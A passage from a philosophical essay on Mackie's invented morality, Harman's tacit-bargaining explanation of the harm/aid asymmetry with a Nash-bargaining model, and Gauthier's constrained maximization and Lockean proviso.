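Rules alone aren't enough, since the same person could ask each time whether to follow the rule. As Hart explains it, people have to acquire a disposition to act on moral grounds without working out the payoff, and others have to know that they have it. This disposition would have helped Hobbes answer the Foole, but Mackie does more than recommend it as a precaution. Over time, people who acquire it come to care about keeping their word for its own sake, so a device that most of them had selfish reasons to welcome changes what they want.

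### Do people everywhere approve of cooperation?

If morality has had the same basic function at all times, different societies should approve of much the same cooperative behaviour. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, with Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, tested a prediction of this kind in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They were testing their own theory, morality-as-cooperation, which resembles Mackie's in treating moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of social life.

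The theory predicts that people will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good wherever they occur: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess. The researchers searched more than 600,000 words of ethnographic records on 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources, and coded whether people there considered each behaviour good or bad. They found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where, according to one account, people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven behaviours were recorded as morally good in most of the societies, with similar frequency in every region.

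A ratio of 961 to 1 is impressive, but the question behind it is fairly narrow. The records don't contain a judgement on every behaviour in every society, and a missing entry could mean that people had no such rule or that no ethnographer wrote it down. The study looked for approval of cooperation, so it can't show that cooperation is all there is to morality. Many societies also have strict rules about food, sex and the sacred, which may or may not help people cooperate. Because the researchers relied on what ethnographers chose to record, the views of chiefs and elders may also be overrepresented.

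In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry published a larger test, *Moral Universals*. They built a dictionary of words associated with the seven behaviours and used a computer to count them in ethnographic passages about morality, adding 196 societies to the original 60. They again found most of the seven in most societies. Counting words is cruder than reading the passages, though. The passages also came from the same archive, so any bias in what ethnographers recorded would affect both studies.

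Deference to superiors is the awkward item on the list for a theory of mutual advantage. Deference can keep the peace, and peace benefits the person who defers. But people can approve of a rule that gives nearly all the gains to the superior. Bravery and loyalty to the group can also help one group rob another. The two studies support Mackie's claim that moral codes promote cooperation, but they don't show how the parties divide the gains.

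### Changing rules without a founding contract

Mackie meant that people invented morality gradually, though his subtitle suggests somebody sitting down to write a moral code, and bargaining models can give the same impression. Brandon compares the process to the growth of language. Nobody designed English or found it in nature. It grew because it met people's needs, and those needs limit what a language can be like. Moral practices grew in the same way, and people who want to improve them have to start from those they already have.

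Mackie does want to improve them. He denies that conventional morality must be exactly what cooperation requires, and says that it "may well need to be in part remade". Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, notes that Mackie thinks the duty to keep faith is worth preserving but suspects that patriotism has outlived its usefulness. The soldiers' case shows why. Loyalty that ties Tom and Dan to their posts helps both of them, but the same loyalty on the enemy's side makes the attack dangerous. A world with less of it everywhere might be safer for soldiers on both sides.

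Brandon thinks reformers can make discoveries of this kind without discovering any moral facts. Critics of savage punishments, for example, showed that such punishments did little to achieve what nearly everyone wanted from them. Others have argued that slavery and torture deform even those who seem to benefit. This second argument matters more to Mackie's project because it gives the stronger party a reason to change. If it fails, and the slaveholder really is better off with slavery, only whatever sympathy he has and pressure from others can move him to change.

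Moral conventions are also less stable than linguistic ones. Someone who speaks English among English speakers has no reason to switch to words nobody else understands, and rowers have no reason to break their rhythm, so these conventions are self-enforcing. But a soldier or a thief can gain by breaking a moral rule while others keep it, so a moral convention can decay even when everyone would be worse off without it. Gradual growth explains where a rule came from, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will last or that each person gains from it. A rule may survive because it suits those who are able to impose it. Mackie says that we are free to remould our moral system to promote "whatever it is that we do value", but "we" includes people who want very different things, and he has no formula for how they should compromise. Binmore later tried to carry out Mackie's programme using such a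 formula.

Hart thought Mackie made remoulding morality sound too easy. Guilt, indignation and remorse normally accompany moral judgements, and Mackie says little about them. If these feelings make the invisible tie hold, a reformer can't announce a new rule and expect the feelings to follow. People may also hold ideals that no sensible compromise can reconcile. These difficulties limit how fast anyone can remake morality more than they refute the idea that people made it, but they count against treating moral reform as only a negotiation over terms.

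### Those who cannot reciprocate

People gain from restraining themselves if others do the same. A person with a severe intellectual disability may have nothing to offer in exchange, and an animal can't agree to anything. Mackie nevertheless argues against cruelty or callousness towards either, because a "humane disposition is a vital part of the core of morality". The disposition is useful because it makes people treat one another decently without first checking what they will gain. Someone who really has it will also dislike suffering in those who can't give anything back.

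The argument depends on how selective people can be in their kindness. As Hart puts Mackie's view, people can't turn a disposition on and off to suit each calculation, so a habit of kindness extends to those whom self-interest would leave out. This is true up to a point, but plenty of people have been devoted to their families and brutal to their slaves, and people who would never hurt a dog eat pigs from factory farms. If a humane disposition can coexist with such large exceptions, it won't reliably protect anyone others can gain by mistreating. It gives the weakest some protection as a by-product of arrangements among the rest, but they have no way to insist on it.

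Mackie says something different about psychopaths who have no sympathy and no capacity for moral feeling or reasoning. Kalf quotes him as saying that such a person "simply stands outside the system of control", which concerns whom the system can influence, not whom it protects. Other people can still lock up a dangerous psychopath, but the invisible tie cannot restrain him. The power to repay others is therefore separate from the wish to treat them well. Mackie's device can help protect a well-meaning person who cannot repay others, because other people may be kind to him, but it has to fall back on force against a powerful person who has no wish to treat others well.

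### Is this consistent with error theory?

Gilbert Harman joked that it was almost as if Mackie had first shown that God does not exist and then considered whether He is wise and loving. If all moral judgements are false, how can Mackie defend some of them in the second half of his book?

Mackie asks what guides to conduct we want people to adopt. According to Berker, he says that the usual debate about whether an act can be wrong whatever its consequences is misleading, since there are no objective prescriptions of either sort. Someone who thinks speed limits have no basis in nature can still argue that 30 is better than 50 outside a school. An error theorist can likewise argue for a rule by showing what would happen if people adopted it. This is consistent with error theory as long as the argument doesn't also assume that people have an objective duty to adopt useful rules.

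But Mackie also keeps using words such as "wrong", and scholars disagree about what he means by them. Kalf thinks he wanted to give them new meanings, as in the "witch" example. In a footnote to *Problems from Locke*, published a year before *Ethics*, Mackie said that ethics needed a "conceptual reform, rather than mere analysis of our present concepts", and that he hoped to discuss it in another book. Kalf argues that if Mackie had only wanted people to keep their moral beliefs, or to pretend to have them, there would have been nothing to invent.

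Victor Moberger thinks a less drastic change would be enough. On his reading, Mackie held that people already use moral words in two ways, only one of which implies objective values. Mackie wanted people to drop that use and keep the other. Ridge, who calls this "conceptual pruning" and defends it, gives the example of luck. Some people think of luck as a quality that makes a person likely to win the next hand of cards, which nobody has. But a player who has been dealt several good hands has been lucky in an ordinary sense. We can give up the first idea and keep the second without redefining the word, so we can't be accused of changing the subject.

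Kalf replies that pruning, which cuts away one use of a word, is only part of what Mackie proposed. Mackie also wanted to change what morality requires, including by replacing the utilitarian's concept of the good, and pruning doesn't do that. Kalf describes Mackie's aims fairly, but pruning and reform seem compatible. Someone could first settle on the harmless sense of "wrong" and then argue about which acts should count as wrong in that sense.

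More radically, Berker argues that Mackie never thought ordinary moral judgements were false, only the assumption of objectivity that comes with them. Similarly, people may assume that colours are in objects exactly as they look, but "this pen is blue" can be true even if that assumption is mistaken. By Berker's count, Mackie says 46 times in his first chapter that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie also called his view "moral subjectivism", and in his last book he described it as "an adequate reply to nihilism about value".

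Berker objects to Moberger's reading that if moral words had two separate senses, Mackie could simply have said that there are no moral values in one of those senses, which he never does. Berker admits that some evidence counts against his own reading too. Mackie called himself a moral sceptic, and he said only that the claim that value statements can't be true or false is open to misinterpretation, when on Berker's reading he should have rejected it.

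The count of 46 to none is hard to attribute to chance, and Berker may well be right about what Mackie believed. His reading makes the book easier to defend but, as he points out, leaves a gap. If people create moral values by adopting them, Mackie ought to say which acts or attitudes do this and what happens when people adopt conflicting standards. On all three readings, any moral claim that survives must get its support from what people want. Scholars disagree about whether "stealing is wrong" is true today or could become true after a reform, but on every reading the claim doesn't bind a thief who shares none of the relevant desires.

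Eriksson and Olson's negotiationism starts from the standard reading and addresses the conflicts that Mackie leaves open. Letting people keep their moral beliefs while they negotiate is more realistic than asking everyone to become an error theorist first, but it could also make the negotiations harder. Two farmers who each want more water can split it, but if each is convinced that the whole stream is his by right, both will regard an equal split as theft. Mackie's approach has the advantage here, provided people can view their moral convictions with the detachment it requires.

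### Rules that people know to be invented

Hart says that for Mackie's device to work, the people who use it must regard it as more than a device. If everyone read Mackie and believed him, morality might no longer bind them.

Mackie thought it would, and he thought people might even be better off. In *Hume's Moral Theory* (1980) he writes that we are more likely to get morality's benefits without its disadvantages if we "see through" its claim to objective authority. In the *Ethics* he also cites John Locke's observation that outlaws and thieves keep faith with one another as "rules of convenience" because their band would otherwise fall apart. Brandon concludes that the rest of us can live with the truth about morality if outlaws can.

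Outlaws are an odd choice of model, however, because a small band depends on every member, watches all of them closely and can kill a traitor. A thief keeps the band's rules because he needs the other members, but he doesn't need the travellers he robs, so the rules don't protect them. The example shows that rules can work among people who know the rules are only convenient, at least where the convenience is obvious to everyone. It gives little reason to expect the same among strangers in a large city.

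Brandon also argues that people care less about objective authority than they suppose. Brandon thinks that if the universe had a creator whose purpose was the flourishing of beetles, nobody would give up human concerns for the beetles, and that if the god Baal was right to demand the sacrifice of children, nobody would start sacrificing them. People would reject these commands because they don't tell human beings how to live, and in doing so would put human life first, as Mackie says they do anyway.

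A believer in objective morality could answer that people reject Baal's command because they are sure it isn't right, not because right and wrong are up to them. Refusing to believe that 2 and 2 make 5, whoever says so, doesn't show that people invented arithmetic. So the thought experiment doesn't establish that morality is invented, though it does suggest that learning it was invented would leave most people's commitments in place, since much of what they care about is how people's lives go.

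A person can also know where a rule came from without asking each time whether to follow it. Someone brought up to be honest may read Mackie, agree completely, and still feel sick about keeping a dead man's purse. Kalf notes that Mackie counts the loss of "inward peace of mind" as a real penalty. For a stranger like this, delivering the purse to the daughter may be what he has most reason to do, even if nobody would find out. Mackie can therefore offer him more than Hobbes could. But the reason consists of feelings he got from his upbringing, and it would be weaker if his teachers had doubted the rule themselves. Brandon accepts that a revised view of morality would undermine many values some people now hold, and nobody knows how well honesty would survive several generations of parents who taught it as a useful invention. To a stranger who feels no shame, Mackie can only say that other people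 have good reason to want him to be different.

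## Harman: why harming counts for more than failing to help

Mackie thought moral rules grew gradually, but he didn't explain how people who want different things settle on one set of them. The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; later published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, 2015) that they bargain, mostly without noticing. Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them, and Harman believed this view reflects a compromise between the rich and the poor.

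### Agreeing without saying so

In Harman's sense, people have an agreement when each of them intends to follow some plan or set of principles, on the understanding that the others intend to follow it too. The agreement can be unspoken, and a habit of acting this way counts as an intention. It makes no sense to ask when people made the agreement, because they agree for as long as they have these intentions. They may not be able to say what they have agreed on. Players in an orchestra, for example, know when someone has broken their understanding, though few of them could write it down.

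In *Justice and Moral Bargaining*, Harman (1983) returns to the two rowers that Mackie took from Hume and considers how fast they row. Each rower keeps adjusting to the other until both row at the same rate, normally somewhere between the rates they would each prefer. Suppose one would like 20 strokes a minute and the other 30. Both would rather row together at 24 than row out of time, but the first would prefer a common rate of 24 and the second 26. Harman thinks that all of morality consists of conventions that people reach, and keep changing, through this kind of bargaining. Sometimes the bargaining is more open, as when a shop finds prices that its customers will pay.

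Harman describes agreements that people actually have. In *Rationality in Agreement* (1988), a commentary on Gauthier, he contrasts this account with Rawls's, in which the agreement is hypothetical, and with Gauthier's view that some principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement.

Harman was a relativist, not an error theorist. He thought "wrong" works like "large". A dog can be large for a chihuahua without being large for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without a comparison. Similarly, an action can be wrong in relation to one agreement and not another, so "it was wrong of him to steal" can be true, which an error theorist would deny. But its truth depends on what people intend, and an error theorist can accept everything Harman says about how those intentions came about.

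He applies this only to "inner judgements", which are judgements about what a person ought to do or whether it was wrong of them to do something. He thinks these judgements imply that the person has a reason to act, and that reasons come from a person's own goals, desires and intentions. His example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, and whose job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. We can call him a criminal and say it is terrible that such killings happen, but Harman thinks we misuse language if we say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because our reasons don't matter to him.

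The philosopher Loren Lomasky disagreed in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), pointing out that it would make sense to tell the gangster that he *ought* to kill Ortcutt and get it over with. If that sentence makes sense, so should its denial, and telling him not to kill Ortcutt is useless rather than senseless. Lomasky may well be right about the language, but this doesn't give the gangster a reason to spare Ortcutt.

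Harman argues that people keep agreements nobody enforces because to agree is to intend to do one's part, and anyone who intends to do something is already motivated to do it. This is true, but it doesn't ensure that the stranger will deliver the dying traveller's purse. The stranger may give up his intention once he has the purse, or he may only have pretended to agree. Harman accepts that someone who only pretends to share the agreement may or may not have a reason to stop pretending.

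### A compromise between the rich and the poor

A doctor has five patients who will die without transplants and a sixth who is healthy. Most people think the doctor must not cut up the sixth patient to save the five, even though doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. Harman takes this example from a debate begun by Philippa Foot. He thinks the judgment would be puzzling if moral feelings came from sympathy, since five deaths should arouse more sympathy than one.

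Harman explains the difference by asking what people with different amounts of power and wealth would accept. Everyone gains if they all try not to harm each other, so everyone can accept a strong rule against harm. But under a strong duty to help those in need, the rich and strong would provide most of the help and get little back, while the poor and weak would get nearly all the benefit. The likely result is a compromise, with a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help. Harman says he is explaining this feature of our morality, not endorsing it.

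Harman's argument works only if people bargained, meaning that they formed their intentions partly to further their own interests and then adjusted them when others wouldn't go along. If they had merely come to agree about some fact, or had all reasoned their way to the same attitude, the interests of the rich wouldn't explain why the duty to help is weak.

Harman uses a different argument to explain why people think they have an inalienable right to defend themselves. Following Hobbes, he points out that nobody can sincerely intend to let others kill them later, because they know they would resist. On his account, a person who can't form an intention can't join an agreement that requires it.

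### A model of the compromise

Harman gives no numbers, but a simple model with illustrative figures shows what his argument depends on. Suppose a strict rule against harm is worth 6 each to the rich and the poor, compared with having no agreement. A duty to aid can have any strength *a* from 0 to 1. It takes 4*a* from the rich and gives 5*a* to the poor, so the poor gain more than the rich lose.

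Weakening the rule against harm would make both sides worse off, so neither asks for that, and they bargain only over *a*. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains:

(6 − 4*a*)(6 + 5*a*) = 36 + 6*a* − 20*a*²

This is largest when 6 − 40*a* = 0, or *a* = 0.15. The rich end up with 5.4 and the poor with 6.75. The parties adopt the full rule against harm but less than a sixth of the possible duty to aid, although a full duty would produce the largest total.

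Now suppose the rich can afford walls and guards, so that the rule against harm is worth only 1 to them. The product becomes (1 − 4*a*)(6 + 5*a*), which falls as soon as *a* rises above 0, so there is no duty to aid. This is only because the rich now have less to lose if talks fail. The poor need help as much as before, and helping them is no greater a burden on the rich.

More generally, if the rule against harm is worth *R* to the rich and *P* to the poor, the best value of *a* is (5*R* − 4*P*)/40, or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The duty to aid gets stronger as the rich gain more from the rule, and weaker as the poor do. If the poor are easier to hurt, so that the rule is worth 7.5 to them but still 6 to the rich, the duty again falls to 0, and the poor get less help because they are more vulnerable.

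Harman doesn't say which solution tacit bargaining would follow. With the original figures, minimax relative concession gives a duty to aid with a strength of about 0.41. The egalitarian solution gives no such duty, because the rule against harm already gives each side 6. The duty falls short of full strength in each model, but by different amounts.

### Are the rich also the strong?

Lomasky asks why the rich would accept any duty to aid. If they care only about themselves, even a weak principle of charity is a bad bargain for them. Yet most people think the rich have some duty to help those in need.

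If the model is right, the rich would reject a duty to aid on its own but may accept a small one as part of a package that also protects them from harm. The poor must then be willing to refuse a rule against harm, which they badly want themselves, unless it comes with the duty to aid. That is easier to imagine for an organized movement than for scattered individuals making tacit adjustments.

Christopher New raised a different problem in "Implicit Bargaining and Moral Beliefs" (1977). As Lomasky reports it, New denied that everyone gains from a rule against harm. Suppose one man is strong but poor and another is weak but rich. The rich man would welcome a rule against harm. The strong man would refuse it, because he has little to fear from the rich man and could take his wealth. If some people lose from a rule against harm, just as some lose from a duty to aid, Harman hasn't explained why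 the rule is stricter than the duty.

Harman replied that "The rich can afford armies" (quoted in Lomasky 1980, *Relativism and Rights*). Lomasky grants that wealth and strength are connected, but answers that the poor are usually the largest group in a society and that numbers also bring strength. The balance between the two differs from one society to another.

New's case changes the terms of an agreement but doesn't have to prevent one. Suppose that giving up robbery leaves the strong poor worse off by 2, while the rule against harm is still worth 6 to the rich. The poor will then accept the rule only if enough aid comes with it, and the Nash solution gives a duty to help of 0.95. The rich give aid in return for not being robbed, and helping the poor becomes nearly as strict a requirement as not harming people. The table shows how the duty changes with what the rule against harm is worth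 to each side.

| Situation | Worth to the rich | Worth to the poor | Strength of duty to aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain equally from peace | 6 | 6 | 0.15 |
| The rich can protect themselves | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| The poor are easier to hurt | 6 | 7.5 | 0 |
| The poor are more dangerous | 8 | 6 | 0.4 |
| The poor would gain by robbing the rich | 6 | −2 | 0.95 |

So Harman's explanation requires the rich to be fairly strong, but not too strong. Armies make robbing the rich unattractive, which answers New. But they also make the rich less dependent on the goodwill of the poor, which brings back Lomasky's question about why the rich would accept any duty to aid. A strong enough army could even make harming the poor profitable for the rich, who would then have no reason to accept the rule against harm either.

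Lomasky also thinks that Harman's transplant example doesn't fit his explanation. Rich and poor are about equally likely to get a degenerative disease, so we would expect them to agree more readily about redistributing organs than about redistributing income. This is a strong objection. Suppose six people know that five of them will need an organ, but not which five. Each has a one in six chance of living without the transplants and a five in six chance with them. Self-interested people in that position would vote to let the doctor operate. Harman could reply that healthy people usually know they are healthy and would refuse, or that everyone would be afraid to visit a doctor. Both replies are sensible, but neither depends on differences in wealth.

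Infants are another difficulty, because they have no bargaining power and yet people regard killing them as one of the worst harms. Their parents may bargain for them, but that would protect only the infants whose parents want them. Harman points out that people once considered infanticide as acceptable as many now consider abortion, and he attributes the change largely to pressure for coherence among people's attitudes. He explains concern about cruelty to animals the same way. If he is right, an important part of the rule against harm doesn't come from bargaining.

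### Lomasky's alternative

Lomasky thinks a theory of natural rights in the tradition of John Locke explains the difference between harming and failing to help at least as well. On this view, each person has their own life to lead, and rights protect them from interference. Harming someone interferes with their life. A strong duty to aid would also interfere, because people would have to drop what they were doing whenever they could do slightly more good for somebody else.

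Lomasky acknowledges that a rule against harm can also ruin people's plans, if they can only carry them out by hurting someone. He answers that people can plan around such a rule, because the ways of violating someone's rights are limited and a careful person can avoid them. They can't plan around a strong duty to aid, because others may need help at any time and in endless ways. He also argues that if everyone had the same reason to promote a goal, no matter whose it was, it would no longer be clear what made it one person's goal and not another's.

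Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, responded that relativism is compatible with natural rights and is their only plausible foundation. Lomasky replied that natural rights are supposed to belong to people simply because they are people, whereas rights that come from bargaining belong only to those who are party to the agreement. If Harman were to answer that every group of people would agree to the same basic rights, Lomasky argues, then everyone would already have reasons to accept those rights, and these reasons would support the rights without any bargaining.

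Lomasky is correct that a right can't be both natural in this sense and the product of a convention. The argument about reasons is weaker. Rose and Bill both have reasons to want some agreement, but those reasons don't settle which agreement they will reach, or assure either of them that the other will keep it.

An error theorist can't accept natural rights as moral facts, but can still use Lomasky's point about planning. People who care only about their own projects would want rules they can plan around. They might therefore choose a strict rule against harm and a limited duty to aid even if they were all equally rich and strong. This contractarian explanation doesn't depend on inequality, and it competes with Harman's more directly than one based on natural rights does.

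### Does the explanation discredit the intuition?

Suppose Harman is right, and the duty to aid is weak because the rich wouldn't agree to more. Lomasky thinks anyone who learns this will stop believing harming is really worse than failing to help, since the difference comes only from the bargaining position of the rich. He finds it odd that people would stop accepting a convention that is supposed to be the foundation of morality once they understood it.

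Harman objected that this assumes relativism is false, since the discovery is embarrassing only for someone who thought there was a deeper fact about harming. Lomasky agrees that a convinced relativist wouldn't mind, but points out that Harman had offered the intuition as evidence for relativism, so Harman can't dismiss people's other reactions on the grounds that they conflict with relativism.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about evolution. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, observes that most recent discussion is about whether natural selection undermines moral beliefs, given that it didn't select for true ones. An error theorist already thinks these beliefs are false, so explaining their origin can't discredit them in that way, but it can change people's minds about which rules are worth keeping.

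The rule against harm should survive, because each side still does better with it than without it. The weak duty to aid is less secure. Some of the poor may have accepted it because they believed that failing to help really is less serious. If they learn that it was only the best deal available at the time, they have good reason to press for more when they can get it, while the rich gain nothing by renegotiating.

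*What are we arguing about?*, a 2005 set of lecture notes on Harman, gives two ways of defending an unequal bargain. One is that a deal is fair if both sides agree to it, as a bank's finance charges may be fair even when the bank has all the bargaining power. The other is that an unfair deal is still a deal. It suggests that the rich may prefer the first defence and the poor the second. The second seems to me to describe the poor's position better, since it lets them keep the agreement for now without pretending to like it.

 

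Harman also thinks people can criticize a bargain from within. A group's agreement may include the principle that nobody should exploit another's weak position to impose terms on them. If some members accepted the group's moral rules only because they were in such a position, the agreement is incoherent, and the group's members have a reason of their own to change it. He imagines a society whose principles already count against slavery, but whose members don't see this because they believe the myth that slaves are less than human. Once someone exposes the myth, the owners ought to free their slaves even by the standards of the old agreement.

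In a second society, nothing in the owners' principles counts against slavery. Harman thinks this is unlikely, because treating people differently according to whether their parents were slaves is arbitrary. But habit and self-interest may outweigh the arbitrariness, and then the owners may have no reason to change. The slaves can give them one by organizing and threatening to revolt. Those who can't make such a threat have to rely on the owners' wish to be consistent, which Harman admits is not overwhelming.

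### What would count as evidence?

Harman calls his account a hypothesis and says he can't prove it. Nevertheless, he wrote in 1975 that it "does explain" why avoiding harm matters more than helping. In *Moral Reasoning* (2011), his notes for a talk, he wrote only that tacit bargaining "might explain" it.

The hypothesis would be more convincing if moral opinion followed changes in power. When workers become scarce, or the poor become able to threaten the rich, people should begin to think that failing to help is a more serious wrong. People on both sides would have to change their views about what is wrong, and do so after the change in power. A new welfare law wouldn't be enough evidence, because the rich can pay to avoid unrest without believing they owe anything.

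The difference between harming and failing to help should also be smaller among equals. In a village where everyone is as likely to need help after a bad harvest as to give it, a strong duty to aid benefits everyone on average, provided aid helps the recipient more than it burdens the giver. If these villagers still thought harming was much worse than failing to help, Lomasky's point about planning would explain it better than inequality would.

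The hypothesis is hard to test, partly because Harman allows for so many other influences on moral rules. He says that inertia and coherence shape the rules along with people's desires, and that tacit agreement can explain anything a utilitarian can explain, because considerations of utility may have influenced the agreement. A rule that doesn't match the balance of power therefore needn't count against him. Evidence against the hypothesis would have to come from a pattern across many rules and societies.

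Psychology offers several rival explanations. Robert Coburn suggested that natural selection may have favoured people with a strong disposition to avoid harming others and a weak one to help them. Lomasky notes that Coburn had no direct evidence, and that selection might have worked by making people good at tacit bargaining, in which case both accounts could be true. They still lead us to expect different things, because an inherited disposition should change little when power shifts within a few generations.

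Psychologists have also described an "omission bias", a tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. If people show this bias even when nobody involved is richer or stronger than anyone else, unequal bargaining isn't needed to explain why harming counts for more than failing to help. Unequal bargaining might still explain why the duty to help the poor is as weak as it is.

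Harman later explored an analogy between morality and grammar, which suggests that there may be moral universals as there are linguistic ones. He also noted that whether someone counts as causing a harm can depend on what they were obliged to do. If a patient dies without his medicine, a nurse who didn't give it to him seems to have caused his death, while a visitor who didn't give it to him seems only to have failed to prevent the death. If so, people need a view about who owes help to whom before they can tell harming from failing to help, and a bargain may influence where they draw that line.

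The theory of Levine and colleagues is closer to Harman's, since it treats moral judgement as a search for mutually beneficial agreement by people with limited time and information. But a person could search for such an agreement in their own head, without inheriting a compromise that the rich and poor had already reached. An experiment might help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers could assign wealth and power at random, let groups develop habits of helping and harming over many rounds, and then ask the members how wrong it is to harm someone and how wrong it is to fail to help. If the answers were the same however unequal the groups had been, that would be evidence against Harman's explanation.

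## Gauthier: morality as the agreement of rational bargainers

Harman described compromises that people drift into, and Mackie relied on upbringing to make people keep them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that people who care only about their own interests have good reason to limit how they pursue them, even when no sovereign or sense of shame compels them. He describes morality as the terms of a bargain among everyone.

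This bargain never took place, so Gauthier has to work out what its terms would be. He also has to explain why someone would keep to the terms when they could gain by breaking them. Hobbes couldn't explain this for breaches that would stay secret and go unpunished.

### Constrained maximization

In the cap game, Rose gets more by keeping her cap whatever Bill does. Gauthier calls someone who always acts on this kind of reasoning a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer hands over her cap if she expects Bill to hand over his, and keeps hers otherwise. She isn't an altruist, because she gives nothing to people she knows to be cheats, and in a society of cheats she would behave just as they do.

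Gauthier asks which of these dispositions a self-interested person would choose to have. Koons (1994) points out in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that this assumes people can change how they make decisions. If everyone were transparent, meaning that others could see their dispositions, the choice would be easy. A straightforward maximizer would get 1 each time because nobody would hand them a cap, while two constrained maximizers would swap and get 2 each.

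Gauthier calls people "translucent" because others can often, but not always, predict what they will do. Whether the constrained disposition benefits them depends on how well they can read each other.

Let exploiting a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation *u″*, mutual defection *u′*, and being the lone cooperator 0. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, the straightforward maximizer fools and exploits the constrained one with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect.

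Everyone can therefore count on *u′* as a starting figure. A constrained maximizer adds *u″* − *u′* whenever she and a partner recognize each other, and loses *u′* whenever a cheat fools her. A straightforward maximizer adds 1 − *u′* whenever he fools someone. Their average payoffs are:

Constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

Straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The constrained disposition pays when the top line is larger. Cancelling *u′* and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives the condition:

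*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what cooperators gain from each other. The second represents the loss from living among cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If we divide the payoffs of the cap game by 3, they become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The right-hand side then simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*.

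| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 |

Suppose constrained maximizers recognize each other 80 per cent of the time and cheats fool them 20 per cent of the time. The ratio of these rates is 4, so constrained maximizers do better than cheats if they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half of it, they average 1.3 in the cap game and the cheats average 1.2. If they make up only a tenth, they average 0.9 and the cheats 1.04.

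A person can't choose a high *p* and a low *q* separately, because being quicker to trust people raises both. Someone who trusts everybody has a ratio of 1, which is never enough. Someone who trusts almost nobody may have a high ratio but will rarely swap caps with anyone.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidents in which one constrained maximizer exploits another. He still finds the argument defective, because it seems to apply only to a single person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. This limitation is serious because, if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they choose. A person does better by being constrained when everyone else is constrained and people are good enough at reading each other, but a lone constrained maximizer among cheats can only lose. A population could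 therefore settle either way, like Hobbes's two neighbours, who hold back or strike depending on what they expect of each other. The formula helps explain why honesty lasts where it is already common, but not how it could begin.

It is also unclear how anyone acquires the disposition. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) thinks Gauthier fails to explain this, and suggests that repeated dealings create conventions which reward reliable people and spread information about who is reliable. That would help, since gossip and records raise *p* and lower *q*. But if cheats lose future business, straightforward maximizers also have a reason to behave well, so the disposition matters only where cheating wouldn't damage a person's reputation.

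The dying traveller's purse is such a case. If the traveller could choose a messenger, a stranger who looked honest would get the errand and the fee, and the easiest way to look honest may be to be honest. In that situation Gauthier has an advantage over Hobbes. But a dying man has to use whoever is passing, and if he would hand the purse to anyone, the stranger gains nothing from being honest.

### Dividing the gains

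Gauthier expects a constrained maximizer to refuse a deal that would leave her better off if its terms aren't close to fair. He thinks the principle of minimax relative concession identifies the fair terms.

Gauthier imagines bargaining in two stages. Each person first claims the most that the others could accept. These claims can't all be met, so people then have to concede. A person has no reason to give up 60 per cent of their possible gain if another agreement would require nobody to give up more than 30 per cent. Since everyone is equally rational, each person can expect others to concede only what he or she would concede in their position. They therefore choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession, the share of possible gain a person gives up, as small as possible.

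Gauthier measures concessions as shares of the possible gain because the parties' units of utility aren't comparable. But that doesn't show that rational people would care about these shares. In an older account of haggling by Frederik Zeuthen and John Harsanyi, each person compares what they would lose by accepting the other's latest offer with what they would lose if the deal collapsed. The person for whom the first loss is a smaller fraction of the second concedes next. This process leads to the Nash solution. Both accounts treat the bargainers as equally rational, so equal rationality doesn't settle which rule they would use.

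Koons reconstructs a different argument, based on which schemes would last. The rule also makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, because people keep whatever share of a possible gain they don't concede. Some cheating goes undetected in every scheme, and it is hard to predict who will lose by it. The person with the smallest gain is the most likely to lose all of it to cheating, and then to leave. Suppose one scheme gives three people half of their possible gains each, and another gives two of them 70 per cent and the third 10 per cent. If cheating takes away 20 per cent of each person's possible gain, only the third person in the second scheme is left with no gain and leaves.

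This is a better argument for an error theorist, because it relies on what will happen rather than on what seems fair. But it works only if the others need the third person to stay. Otherwise, they have little reason to improve his share.

### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier measures the parties' gains from a starting point set by the Lockean proviso, not from whatever they have managed to seize. He adapts the proviso from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. As quoted in Lehning's *Right constraints?* (1990), it "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another".

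To decide whether Rose has made Bill worse off, Gauthier compares Bill's situation with what he could have expected if she had been absent, the no-interaction baseline. She makes him worse off if she dams his stream, but not if she sees that his crops are failing and doesn't help, because they would have failed without her too. The distinction between harming and failing to help is therefore part of Gauthier's theory before any bargaining begins, whereas Harman traced it to a compromise between rich and poor. The proviso does allow someone to worsen another's situation to avoid worsening their own.

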